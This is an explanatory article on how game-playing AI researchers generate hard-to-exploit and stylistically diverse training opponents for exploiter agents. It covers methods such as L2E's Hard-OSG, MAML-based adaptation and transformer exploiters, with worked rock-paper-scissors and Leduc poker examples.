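# Generating hard-to-exploit and stylistically diverse training opponents, and their effect on learned exploiters

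## Exploiting an opponent, and why the training opponents matter

In game-playing artificial intelligence, an exploiter is an agent that learns to earn as much as possible from each particular opponent, including opponents it has not met before. A poker player does this when they notice that someone folds to every large bet and start bluffing that person more often. A software exploiter learns by playing many games against training opponents, and what it can do afterwards depends heavily on which opponents it trained against. A handful of hand-written opponents covers little of the variety in how others play, so researchers have built algorithms that generate opponents automatically. *L2E* (Learning to Exploit; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed generating opponents that are both hard to exploit and different from one another in style.

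### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Most of this research concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. For a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a policy is three probabilities, one for each move.

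Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half of the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. No mixture of moves earns more than the best single move, so paper is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this fixed opponent.

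A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose every move with probability one third. The payoff at equilibrium is the value of the game, here 0. Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a strategy, beyond that value. In the notation of Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, the exploitability of player *i*'s strategy $\sigma_i$ is

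$$\varepsilon(\sigma_i) = v_{-i}(BR_{-i}(\sigma_i), \sigma_i) - v_{-i}^*$$

where $-i$ stands for the other player, $v_{-i}$ for that player's expected payoff, $BR_{-i}(\sigma_i)$ for the best response and $v_{-i}^*$ for the other player's equilibrium value. The rock-heavy opponent therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, an opponent who always plays rock has 1, and the equilibrium strategy has 0, as equilibrium strategies do in every two-player zero-sum game. Poker papers often give a related figure, NashConv, which adds up the exploitabilities of both players' strategies. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide it by two to get exploitability.

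Equilibrium play is safe, but in rock-paper-scissors it averages 0 against every opponent. In *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an opponent who always plays rock, against whom always playing paper averages 1. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) call the equilibrium view pessimistic because it assumes an optimal opponent, while human players and even the best programs have weaknesses.

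That pessimism can mean winning far fewer points than possible. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs from old programming competitions and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. An algorithm that searches for an equilibrium averaged around zero or slightly below. Greenberg, the strongest of the hand-written programs, averaged 288 points per match and lost no more than about 4 points per match to any of the others. So a clever enough program can exploit others without losing much itself. A pure best response lacks this protection. For example, always playing paper loses a point per round once the opponent switches to scissors.

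### Leduc poker

Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden information and no sequence of moves within a round, so most experiments on exploiters use Leduc poker (or Leduc hold'em), which Southey and colleagues designed as a miniature of Texas hold'em. The six-card deck has a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Each player puts 1 chip into the pot and receives one private card. After a first round of betting, the dealer turns up a public card, and a second round follows. A player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the other player's bet, or raise. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two per round. If nobody folds, a player whose private card has the same rank as the public card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins, and players with equal ranks split the pot (*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026).

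The game is small, but it leaves room for bluffing and for style, meaning how an opponent tends to act in given situations. One player might raise with a jack where another would fold it. Caen and colleagues note that Leduc has only 936 information sets (situations that a player can tell apart), so a computer can calculate an equilibrium, and the best response to any given opponent, to high precision. Researchers can then compare an exploiter's winnings with the most it could have won. For example, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74 for an opponent that picks actions uniformly at random, which makes its exploitability about 2.37 chips per hand.

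### One opponent, one learning problem

Finding a best response in rock-paper-scissors takes three lines of arithmetic. In larger games an agent has to learn it, and a simple observation makes this possible with ordinary tools. Wu and colleagues describe a two-player game by a transition function $T(s, a_B, a_O)$, which gives the probabilities of the next state after the learner *B* takes action $a_B$ and the opponent *O* takes action $a_O$ in state $s$, together with a reward function $R_B$. If the opponent's policy $\pi_O$ never changes, then $a_O$ is merely a random draw from $\pi_O(\cdot \mid s)$, and both functions can absorb it. For the transitions this gives

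$$T_B^O(s, a_B) = T(s, a_B, a_O), \qquad a_O \sim \pi_O(\cdot \mid s)$$

and a new reward function $R_B^O$ follows from $R_B$ in the same way. Only one decision-maker remains. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions, the state changes with fixed probabilities and rewards follow. From the learner's side the opponent has become part of the environment, much like the shuffled deck.

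Any standard reinforcement-learning method can now search for the best response. Timbers and colleagues combined learning with a search that could consult the opponent's policy. Against the random Leduc player, they recovered 4.72 of the available 4.74 when the learner stored its values in a table, and 4.07 when it used a neural network. The problem is also easier than learning to play the game well in general. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker and the agents its developers trained to beat frozen copies of it. A compact network was enough for those agents because the environment doesn't change during training when the opponent is frozen.

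Changing the opponent changes the functions $T_B^O$ and $R_B^O$, and so changes the problem. Each opponent is in effect one training task, and a set of training opponents plays the same role for an exploiter as a set of labelled pictures does for an image classifier. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a separate learner against each of their 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, training took millions of matches. An exploiter facing a new opponent may get only a few dozen games, too few to learn from scratch, so it has to use something it learned from earlier opponents. In L2E this is a base policy, a starting policy that a few updates on games against the new opponent turn into an adapted policy.

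All of this holds only while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Southey and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic in poker, but they made it because modelling opponents who learn was hard even in very small games.

### Why self-play is not enough

The easiest training opponent to obtain is the learner itself. In self-play, an agent practises against its own current or recent policy, so its opponent improves at the same pace as it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits self-play for AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and Go. Generating other opponents takes extra work, so they need to offer something that self-play does not.

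In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the outcome between agents $v$ and $w$ is the difference of their ratings, $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$. In such a game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play improves steadily. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the agent is back where it began. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some agents come with losses to others. Most games have both. Cycles often arise in poker and StarCraft, where players have hidden information.

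Smaller steps do not solve the problem. Savcı (2026) explains in *GARIP* that if both players in a zero-sum game repeatedly adjust their probabilities a little in the direction of higher payoff, their strategies circle around the equilibrium. The average over time approaches the equilibrium, but the latest strategy never does, and deep-learning practitioners usually keep the latest network.

Cycling is hard to notice during training. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a grid game where players claim and lock tiles. One agent beat a randomly moving opponent 73.5% of the time after 8,000 games, but only 21.6% of the time after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because the two had adapted to each other equally. Singh then replaced the partner with the random player in a fifth of the training games, and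 the win rate against the random player averaged 77.1% over ten runs. This is good evidence that agents lose skills they stop practising. It is weak evidence about how they would fare against an unfamiliar opponent, because the random player was now used for both training and testing.

Self-play does more harm in games where the opponent's behaviour matters more. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of team games in Minecraft, includes a test in which a language-model agent played 20 games in a row against a copy of itself. In a scenario where the teams' strategies hardly interact, its average score difference against the built-in opponents improved from −8 to −1.8 within 15 games. In a scenario where they interact strongly, the difference fell from 3 to −5.2. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same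 contrast when they took agents that had learned in pairs and re-paired them across training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. The re-paired agents lost between 34% and 72% of their reward in laser tag, depending on the map, but almost none in an apple-gathering game.

### Why a few scripted opponents are not enough

A designer can avoid these cycles by training the exploiter against a fixed set of scripted opponents. The exploiter learns to beat that set, but the skill carries over only partly to other opponents. Lanctot and colleagues trained an exploiter against 33 of their rock-paper-scissors programs and tested it on the remaining 10, repeating this for 50 different splits. It earned 120 to 130 points per match against the held-out programs, compared with about 220 for an exploiter trained and tested on the same programs. That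 is still more than half, though 33 programs by many different authors are an unusually varied training set.

An agent trained on poorer opponents can lose even to one with a very simple strategy. As a comparison for L2E, Wu and colleagues used MAML, a general method for making a network quick to adapt, to train an agent on opponents specified by hand or generated at random. After three updates on games of Leduc poker, this agent won 1.27 per game against an opponent that acts at random, but lost 0.23 per game to one that always calls and 1.42 to one that bets according to the strength of its hand. The L2E agent, which had trained on opponents that L2E generated, won 0.42, 1.34 and 0.38 against the same three. Both agents adapt by the same kind of update, so the difference probably comes mostly from the opponents they trained on.

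### Difficulty and variety

Wu and colleagues want each generated opponent to be hard to exploit, so that training exposes weaknesses in the learner's ability to adapt. They also want the opponents to differ in style, so that this ability carries over to opponents the learner has not trained against.

Difficult opponents are useful partly for a mathematical reason. When the chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve of the rating difference, as in the Elo system used in chess, the curve is almost flat once the learner is far ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the gradient, the signal that tells the learner which way to change, then nearly vanishes. Opponents can also be too strong to learn from. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises practising equally against all of an agent's past versions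 because some are too weak to learn from and others too strong.

Making training opponents hard to exploit is of little use unless they are also diverse, and the reverse is also true. Balduzzi and colleagues see no value in agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Li and colleagues observe that strategies closer to equilibrium are typically harder to exploit, so a generator that optimized only for difficulty could produce near-equilibrium players that all have almost no weaknesses for the learner to find.

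A hard-to-exploit opponent is one from which a particular learner earns little even after adapting. Such an opponent can still have high exploitability. Wu and colleagues describe the random Leduc player as weak but hard to exploit because it has no evident style, yet its exploitability is more than 2 chips per hand. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but finding the winning reply takes far more training against the strong program. How hard an opponent is to exploit also depends on the learner. The L2E agent won 0.42 per game from the random player, while the MAML agent won three times as much.

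### What "stable" and "plateau" can mean

Researchers often credit good training opponents with stabilizing learning and preventing plateaus. "Stability" and "plateau" can each refer to more than one timescale, and results on one timescale are only weak evidence about the others.

One timescale is adaptation steps, the updates an exploiter makes while playing a new opponent. Adaptation is stable if each step reliably raises the exploiter's reward, and it plateaus when further steps stop raising it. In a grid soccer game, Wu and colleagues found that an agent trained without either kind of generated opponent did about as well after two steps as after one. They call this unstable, but it could equally be called a plateau.

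Training iterations are the updates that shape the base policy before it meets any test opponent, and performance can be unstable across them. Singh's agent fell from 73.5% to 21.6% during training. A plateau can mean that training has converged or that it has stalled. Wu and colleagues saw the L2E agent's results in rock-paper-scissors level off during training and took this as a sign of convergence. In the Leduc experiments of Lanctot and colleagues, the exploitability of one method's strategies levelled off while a rival method went on to reach lower values, so the first method had stalled.

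Finally, methods differ in how much their results vary across random seeds. Singh's average of 77.1% covers ten runs that ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%. The two weakest were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread reflects how fast each run learned rather than how good it would eventually have become. Savcı counted how often two methods that stabilise self-play by pulling the policy towards its own past collapsed into an exploitable policy. One did so in 10 of 40 runs and the other in none, although the two performed equally well at their best settings.

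## How a policy learns to adapt to a new opponent

L2E trains its exploiter in two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the base policy to one opponent, and the outer loop changes the base policy so that the adapted policy earns more. Several later exploiters keep their weights fixed during a match and adapt through the network's input, which includes a record of earlier games against the same opponent.

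### The two loops of L2E

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the base policy. The loss against a training opponent $O_i$ is the expected reward with its sign reversed:

$$L_i(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the learner's reward at time $t$ when it plays $O_i$ with weights $\theta$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ can give later rewards less weight. In the inner loop, the base policy plays 20 games against $O_i$ and then takes one gradient step:

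$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The learner cannot calculate the gradient exactly, so it uses the 20 games to estimate it. Roughly, the step makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and the others less likely. The new weights $\theta_i'$ define the adapted policy.

The outer loop measures how much the adapted policies earn. Wu and colleagues draw 40 opponents at a time, adapt the base policy to each of them separately, and update the original weights with a step size $\beta$ of 0.01:

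$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The losses are those of the adapted policies, but the gradient is taken with respect to the base policy's weights. By the chain rule, each term of this gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last factor gives the direction in which the adapted weights should move to earn more. The factor in front of it contains second derivatives, which describe how a change in the starting weights alters the inner step itself. The outer loop therefore looks for starting weights from which a single step achieves a lot.

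This objective does not include the base policy's winnings. The base policy could lose all of its first 20 games against an opponent and still score very well if the adapted policy wins afterwards. That is reasonable for a long match, but less so against an opponent who leaves after 30 games.

To test the exploiter, Wu and colleagues run only the inner loop, for three steps instead of one. Each step needs new games because the gradient estimate is only valid for the policy that played them, so at 20 games per step the exploiter plays 60 games. Everything it has learned about its opponent is then in its weights. In Leduc poker, the network's input is seven numbers about the current hand, such as the private card, the public card and the size of the pot, and includes nothing from earlier hands.

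### What L2E takes from MAML

Both update formulas come from MAML, a method that *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed for any model that learns by gradient descent. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, each training example is a whole task. Each task in L2E is an opponent. In one of the original MAML experiments, each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network took a gradient step on ten points from the wave before predicting the rest of it.

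A network trained with MAML could continue a wave into a region where it had seen no points. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves at once could not, even after further training on the points from the new wave. Finn and colleagues attribute this failure to contradictory training examples, since the same input has different correct outputs on different waves. An exploiter has the same problem because bluffing with a jack is right against an opponent who folds too often and wrong against one who always calls. A policy trained against both without adapting ends up with a compromise.

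Finn and colleagues describe MAML as a search for sensitive weights, where a small change in the direction of a new task's gradient greatly improves performance on that task. They applied it to reinforcement learning, including a simulated robot that has to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. For a simpler task, moving a point to an unknown goal, they trained with one update on 20 trajectories, the same numbers L2E uses for its opponents. The policies kept improving with more updates than they were trained for, so it is reasonable for L2E to use one update in training and three at test.

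The second derivatives add a lot of computation to the outer step. Finn and colleagues left them out on an image-recognition benchmark, and accuracy after seeing one example per class fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%, while the network computation ran about a third faster. Most of the benefit on that benchmark came from evaluating the gradient at the adapted weights. Rewards in a card game are much noisier than image labels, so this result may not hold for exploiters.

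In MAML, the designer chooses the training tasks. L2E instead trains its opponents against the current base policy, so the tasks change as the exploiter improves.

### Is an equilibrium a bad place to start?

Wu and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors to see what kind of base policy L2E produces. A strategy in this game can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the corners stand for always playing rock, paper or scissors and the centre is the equilibrium. The base policy ended up near the centre but not on it. Against an opponent who always plays rock, three adaptation steps brought it close to always playing paper.

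For comparison, they trained a second network to imitate the equilibrium strategy and let it adapt to the same opponent. It moved towards paper much more slowly. They attribute this to L2E having trained its base policy to adapt, whereas the equilibrium network was essentially a random player without such training.

This result might suggest that the equilibrium is a bad starting point, but a small calculation shows that it need not be. Take a policy with one parameter $\theta_a$ for each move $a$, and let the probability of each move be

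$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{c\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{c\theta_b}}$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores (called logits) into probabilities. Here the logits are the parameters multiplied by a constant $c$. If all the parameters are zero, each move has probability one third whatever $c$ is, so the policy is exactly at equilibrium.

Against always-rock, the payoff $u(a)$ is 1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors, and the uniform policy's expected reward $J$ is 0. The gradient is

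$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = c\,\pi(a)\,\big(u(a) - J\big) = \frac{c\,u(a)}{3}$$

A step of size 0.1 therefore raises paper's parameter to $c/30$ and lowers scissors' parameter to $-c/30$. Multiplying by $c$ again gives logits of $c^2/30$ and $-c^2/30$. If $c$ is 1, the probability of paper rises from 0.33 to 0.34, and the expected reward is about 0.02 per round. If $c$ is 5, the probability rises to 0.62 and the reward to 0.50. After three exact gradient steps, paper's probability is 0.37 if $c$ is 1 and 0.91 if $c$ is 5.

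Two policies can therefore play the same strategy and adapt at very different speeds. This supports the part of Wu and colleagues' explanation about training, since MAML-style training can adjust such scales inside a network. It also means that playing at random did not in itself hold the second network back. Their two networks differed in both strategy and weights, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of each. A better comparison would train a network to adapt quickly while holding its starting strategy at the equilibrium.

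Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, found the same effect in an even simpler problem. Each task was to learn the slope $s$ of a line, and the slopes averaged zero across tasks. They compared the model $\hat{y} = cx$ with the model $\hat{y} = abx$, which can represent the same lines but has two parameters. In the first model, MAML sets $c$ to 0, and one step on a new task moves it only to $\alpha s$, which is a tenth of the way to $s$ if the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the second model, one of the solutions MAML can find is $a = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $b = 0$. This also predicts zero everywhere, but one step changes $b$ to $\sqrt{\alpha}\,s$, so the product $ab$ is exactly $s$.

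Arnold and colleagues conclude that the upper layers of a deep network help MAML by controlling how the lower layers change. In the softmax example, the constant $c$ has the same role as $a$.

A large multiplier speeds up adaptation but also amplifies errors in the gradient, so it is not always better. My calculation used the exact gradient, but in poker the gradient has to be estimated from the hands played, and 20 hands can easily contain a run of lucky cards.

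 The outer loop trains on the same kind of noisy estimates, so it should favour a scale that still works with only 20 games.

The starting strategy matters too, because the gradient for each move is proportional to how often the policy already plays it. Suppose the base policy plays rock 98% of the time and the other two moves 1% each. Even with $c$ at 5, one exact step against always-rock raises paper only from 1% to 1.03%. With 20 real rounds, the policy also has an 82% chance of never trying paper. This is probably why L2E's base policy settles near the centre, where every move is common enough for its probability to grow quickly.

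### Adapting without changing the weights

A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, processes a sequence and can draw on information from other positions at each position. A transformer exploiter's input includes the history of play against the current opponent. It plays its base policy when the history is empty and adapts as the history grows, without taking gradient steps during the match. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over L2E, which they say needs retraining for every new opponent, although L2E's retraining takes only a few gradient steps.

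Their own method, ICE (In-Context Exploiter), trains a transformer to imitate the progress of another learning algorithm. For each training opponent, they run PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and record its games as it learns. The early games show a beginner and the later ones a player who has found some of the opponent's weaknesses. The transformer $M_\theta$ then learns to predict every action in these records by minimizing

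$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log M_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(i)}, I_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $i$ numbers the opponents, $a_t$ is the action PPO took, $I_t$ is the information set it faced, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of information sets, actions and rewards before that. PPO's early mistakes are targets as well. The network can only predict the whole record well if its actions improve as the history gets longer, and this improvement is what Li and colleagues want it to reproduce against new opponents. One model learns to play from every position at the table.

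Other methods imitate a fully trained best response, without the mistakes it made while learning. In IOM, the version in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025), a trained best response plays several games against its opponent. A transformer then learns to predict the best response's next action from a stretch of the opponent's observations and actions in the previous game, recent events in the current game, and the total reward still to come. In a real match, the user sets the reward input to the return they want, and the opponent data comes from the previous game against the actual opponent.

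IOM takes the opponent's observations as input, which are hard to obtain in poker because they include private cards that stay hidden when someone folds. Jing and colleagues tested it on a chase, a food-gathering game and a cooperative cooking game instead. The transformer also trains on histories from games played by a best response, but in a match the histories come from its own games, which may lead to different situations.

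StratFormer uses only what a poker player can see. Caen and colleagues give the transformer 25 numbers for every decision by either player. Fifteen of them are running frequencies of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in five kinds of situation, such as when facing a raise. The network outputs both a prediction of the opponent's next action and the exploiter's own policy. Its input can cover about 375 hands.

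The policy's training target is a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the exact best response. For an opponent with exploitability $\varepsilon$, measured in big blinds (a standard poker stake) per hand, the equilibrium's weight is

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0.35 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{0.40}\right)$$

The network learns only from the best response when the opponent's exploitability is 0.40 or more. At an exploitability of 0.15, the equilibrium has a weight of about 0.22. This is meant to make the exploiter take fewer risks against nearly perfect opponents, because there is little to win against them.

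*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent with PPO on the chips it wins and loses, without imitation targets. One transformer condenses each completed hand into a summary, and a second combines the summaries into a description of the session so far. Separate parts of the network process the cards and the betting in the current hand, so the researchers can hide the history from a trained agent and measure how much its winnings depend on it. Unlike StratFormer, the agent receives the individual actions and revealed cards, and must learn which statistics matter.

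### What each learner needs from its training opponents

These choices determine how much work a new training opponent creates before the exploiter can learn from it.

| Learner | Training signal | Needed for each training opponent |
|---|---|---|
| L2E | Reward after one adaptation step | Games against it |
| ICE | Actions recorded while PPO learns | A full PPO training run against it |
| IOM | Actions of a trained best response | A trained best response and the opponent's observations |
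| StratFormer | Equilibrium strategy and exact best response | Its exact strategy, best response and exploitability |
| AlphaExploitem | Reward in every hand | Games against it |

L2E and AlphaExploitem can use a new opponent immediately, which suits a generator that keeps producing opponents during training. The other methods have to prepare each opponent first. Jing and colleagues reduce this work by keeping a small group of best-response learners and retraining them for each new batch of opponents instead of starting from scratch. Caen and colleagues generated StratFormer's data about ten times faster in the part of training that did not need best responses, even in a game as small as Leduc poker. They expect that a game as large as Texas Hold'em would require approximations.

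This preparation gives the learner a target for every decision. A learner that relies on reward must find good responses by trial and error, and Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that PPO needs a lot of data.

However, an exploiter that imitates best responses sees no examples of probing. A best response is built for an opponent whose strategy is already known, so it never makes a move just to find out how the opponent will react. PPO's learning records do contain experiments, but these are mostly random. Training on reward could in principle teach deliberate probing if the algorithm credits an early move for winnings in later hands.

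Most of these learners also train against opponents whose strategies stay fixed. AlphaExploitem is a partial exception, because some of its opponents are earlier versions of itself, which also adapt to the history of play. If an opponent changes strategy mid-match, the learner's input affects how quickly it can respond. IOM's information about the opponent goes back only one game, so it soon stops reflecting old habits. StratFormer's frequencies accumulate from the first hand, so after 300 hands against a cautious player, it would take many aggressive hands to shift them.

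## Training opponents that the learner cannot exploit

L2E generates difficult opponents by training each one against a learner that has already adapted to it. Wu and colleagues call this procedure hard opponent strategy generation (Hard-OSG). It runs at the start of every training iteration, so each new opponent targets the base policy's current weaknesses.

### Hard-OSG step by step

The opponent is a neural network with weights $\phi$, which start at random values. Hard-OSG repeats these steps 20 times:

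1. The base policy, with weights $\theta$, plays a small number of games against the opponent.
2. One gradient step on those games turns $\theta$ into adapted weights $\theta'$, as in the inner loop.
3. The opponent plays new games against the adapted policy.
4. The opponent takes one gradient step that raises its own reward in the new games.

In symbols, each repetition computes

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_B(\theta, \phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi L_O(\phi, \theta')$$

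where $L_B$ is the learner's loss as before, $L_O$ is the opponent's, and both players use the same step size $\alpha$ of 0.1. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the opponent gains comes out of the adapted learner's earnings. The base policy itself doesn't change during the procedure. Hard-OSG discards $\theta'$ after each repetition and adapts again from $\theta$.

The finished opponent becomes the first member of a group of up to five, and a separate procedure makes the others differ from it in style. The group then joins the opponent pool, from which L2E draws the 40 opponents for its next update of the base policy. Training in Leduc poker takes about 300 iterations, so Hard-OSG builds about 300 opponents, each from a new random start.

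### One round in rock-paper-scissors

We can work through one repetition by hand, using the softmax policy from the previous section with $c = 5$. Suppose the base policy plays each move with probability one third, and the opponent plays rock with probability 0.6 and paper and scissors with probability 0.2 each. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.4 points per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −0.4.

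One exact gradient step raises the learner's probability of playing paper to 0.45, and the adapted policy earns 0.087 per round. The base policy earns 0, and a best response would earn 0.4.

The opponent now plays against the learner's adapted policy. Scissors has an expected payoff of 0.13 for the opponent, because the learner plays paper more often than rock. Paper has an expected payoff of 0.09, and rock −0.22. The opponent's gradient step therefore moves probability from rock to both paper and scissors.

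| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent at the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Learner after adapting | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Opponent after its update | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

In the next repetition, the learner starts again with every probability at one third, adapts to the new opponent and earns 0.047, about half as much as before. After 20 repetitions with exact gradients, each of the opponent's probabilities is within half a percentage point of one third, and the learner earns almost nothing.

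If the base policy instead has a serious gap, like the one in the previous section that plays rock 98% of the time, Hard-OSG soon produces an opponent that plays mostly paper. Against an opponent that always plays paper, the learner still plays rock about 98% of the time after one exact adaptation step and loses 0.97 points per round, even though scissors would win every round. Hard-OSG therefore approaches the equilibrium when the learner adapts well from a balanced start, but finds a highly exploitable opponent when the learner adapts badly.

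### Beating the adapted policy without misleading it

The opponent's weights affect its reward directly, through how it plays against the adapted policy $\theta'$, and indirectly, because the learner reached $\theta'$ by adapting to games that this opponent played. As Wu and colleagues write the algorithm, the opponent's gradient includes only the direct effect and treats $\theta'$ as a fixed part of the environment. The opponent therefore learns to beat the adapted policy, but not to make the learner adapt badly.

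In the rock-paper-scissors example this hardly matters. Write $q_a$ for the opponent's probability of move $a$. If the base policy is uniform and the step is small, the adapted policy earns approximately

$$k \sum_a \left(q_a - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2, \qquad k = \frac{\alpha c^2}{3}$$

The full derivative with respect to $q_a$ is $2k(q_a - \tfrac{1}{3})$. With the adapted policy held fixed, it is $k(q_a - \tfrac{1}{3})$. Ignoring the learner's reaction therefore halves the gradient without changing its direction, so the opponent moves toward the same point more slowly.

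The two gradients can point in different directions in poker, because the hands the learner trains on may not resemble the hands it plays afterwards. For example, an opponent could fold often to small bets, which would teach the learner to bet more, and then defend well in the large pots that more betting creates. Hard-OSG could find such a strategy by chance, but its gradient does not reward the opponent for drawing the learner into those pots.

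Even the full gradient could not teach opponents every kind of deception, because each opponent plays one fixed strategy while the learner adapts and afterwards. It cannot, for example, play rock for 20 games and then switch to scissors. Against a fixed strategy, a small enough exact gradient step never lowers the learner's expected reward. An opponent can make that step useless, or benefit when the step is too large or when 20 games give a poor estimate, but it has few ways to make adaptation harm the learner.

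The simplification means Hard-OSG takes little compute, because the opponent needs only an ordinary policy gradient, without the second derivatives in L2E's outer loop. But the exploiter is not deliberately trained against opponents that feign a weakness.

### Three meanings of "hard to exploit"

Researchers use "hard to exploit" for at least three properties:

- **Low exploitability.** Even a best response gains little. This depends only on the opponent and the game.
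- **Low earnings for this learner.** The learner earns little after a few adaptation steps. This also depends on the base policy, the step size and the number of games.
- **No visible pattern.** The opponent has no obvious style for an observer to recognise.

Hard-OSG minimizes the learner's earnings. Wu and colleagues, however, call the random Leduc player hard to exploit because it lacks a pattern. That player is highly exploitable because it folds a king as readily as a jack and therefore gives chips away, whether or not anyone can describe its style.

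L2E's results in BigLeduc, a larger game with 24 cards in 12 ranks and up to six raises per round, also count against the explanation. The L2E agent won 0.82 per game from the random player, 0.74 from one that always calls and 0.68 from one that raises. These differences are small compared with the spread of the results, but the random player was clearly no harder to exploit than the two with an obvious style. It was probably hard to exploit in Leduc more because of this particular learner than because it lacked a pattern.

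An opponent can also have a recognisable style without being exploitable. An equilibrium poker player treats strong and weak hands differently, but even someone who knew its strategy exactly could not exploit it. The opponent who always plays paper has the most obvious pattern possible and is as exploitable as possible, yet the rock-heavy learner loses almost every round to it.

This last kind of opponent is the most valuable for training an exploiter, because the learner earns little against it while a best response would earn a lot. Hard-OSG uses only the learner's earnings, so it cannot distinguish such an opponent from one that is near equilibrium.

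### When the opponent has nothing left to teach

The main objection to training on ever harder opponents is that the learner eventually cannot exploit them. Once the learner has closed the gaps in its ability to adapt, the hardest opponent left is an equilibrium player. Against a uniform rock-paper-scissors player, every move earns zero on average, so the inner-loop gradient is exactly zero. The outer-loop gradient is also zero, because no choice of starting weights would earn more.

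When the learner trains on real games, its policy changes even against the uniform player, where it has only noise to adapt to. Twenty rounds contain some lucky wins, and these shift the gradient estimate as if they reflected a weakness in the opponent. In the softmax policy with $c$ at 5, luck alone typically shifts each logit by about 0.2, while the true signal from the opponent who plays rock 60% of the time is a shift of only 0.33.

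Poker is less extreme, because an equilibrium player still punishes plain mistakes such as folding the best hand, so training against one can teach a learner not to lose. After three adaptation steps in Leduc, the L2E agent lost 0.03 per game to an approximate equilibrium player, while the MAML agent lost 0.77. An agent that fitted an explicit model of its opponent lost 0.36. This result is useful for L2E, but avoiding losses to a nearly perfect player is a different skill from exploiting a weak one.

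In two other experiments, the available reward shrank as the opponent became harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that best responses to an early training copy of its Liar's Poker program earned about 1.0 units per game, while best responses to later copies earned only about 0.25. Caen and colleagues found the same tendency with StratFormer, which gained 0.821 big blinds per hand against a very aggressive player with an exploitability of 1.26 and 0.173 against a milder version with an exploitability of 0.46. It lost 0.050 against the equilibrium strategy.

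The simplest way for a generator to avoid this is to stop early. Hard-OSG does so to some extent, because each opponent gets only 20 updates from a random start. In the example above, 20 exact updates were enough to reach the equilibrium, but noisy updates of a neural network in Leduc poker are much less likely to reach it. Wu and colleagues did not measure how exploitable their generated opponents were, so it is unclear how much the learner could gain by exploiting them.

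Another remedy is to keep weak opponents in training. Murgoci and colleagues train AlphaExploitem against three groups of opponents. The first is a league of strong players, in which the current agent replaces the lowest-rated member once its own rating is higher. The second is a set of deliberately flawed players, and the third is a long history of the agent's earlier versions, many of which also had flaws. The deliberately flawed players never improve, so the agent always has someone to exploit, but people have to decide which flaws to include.

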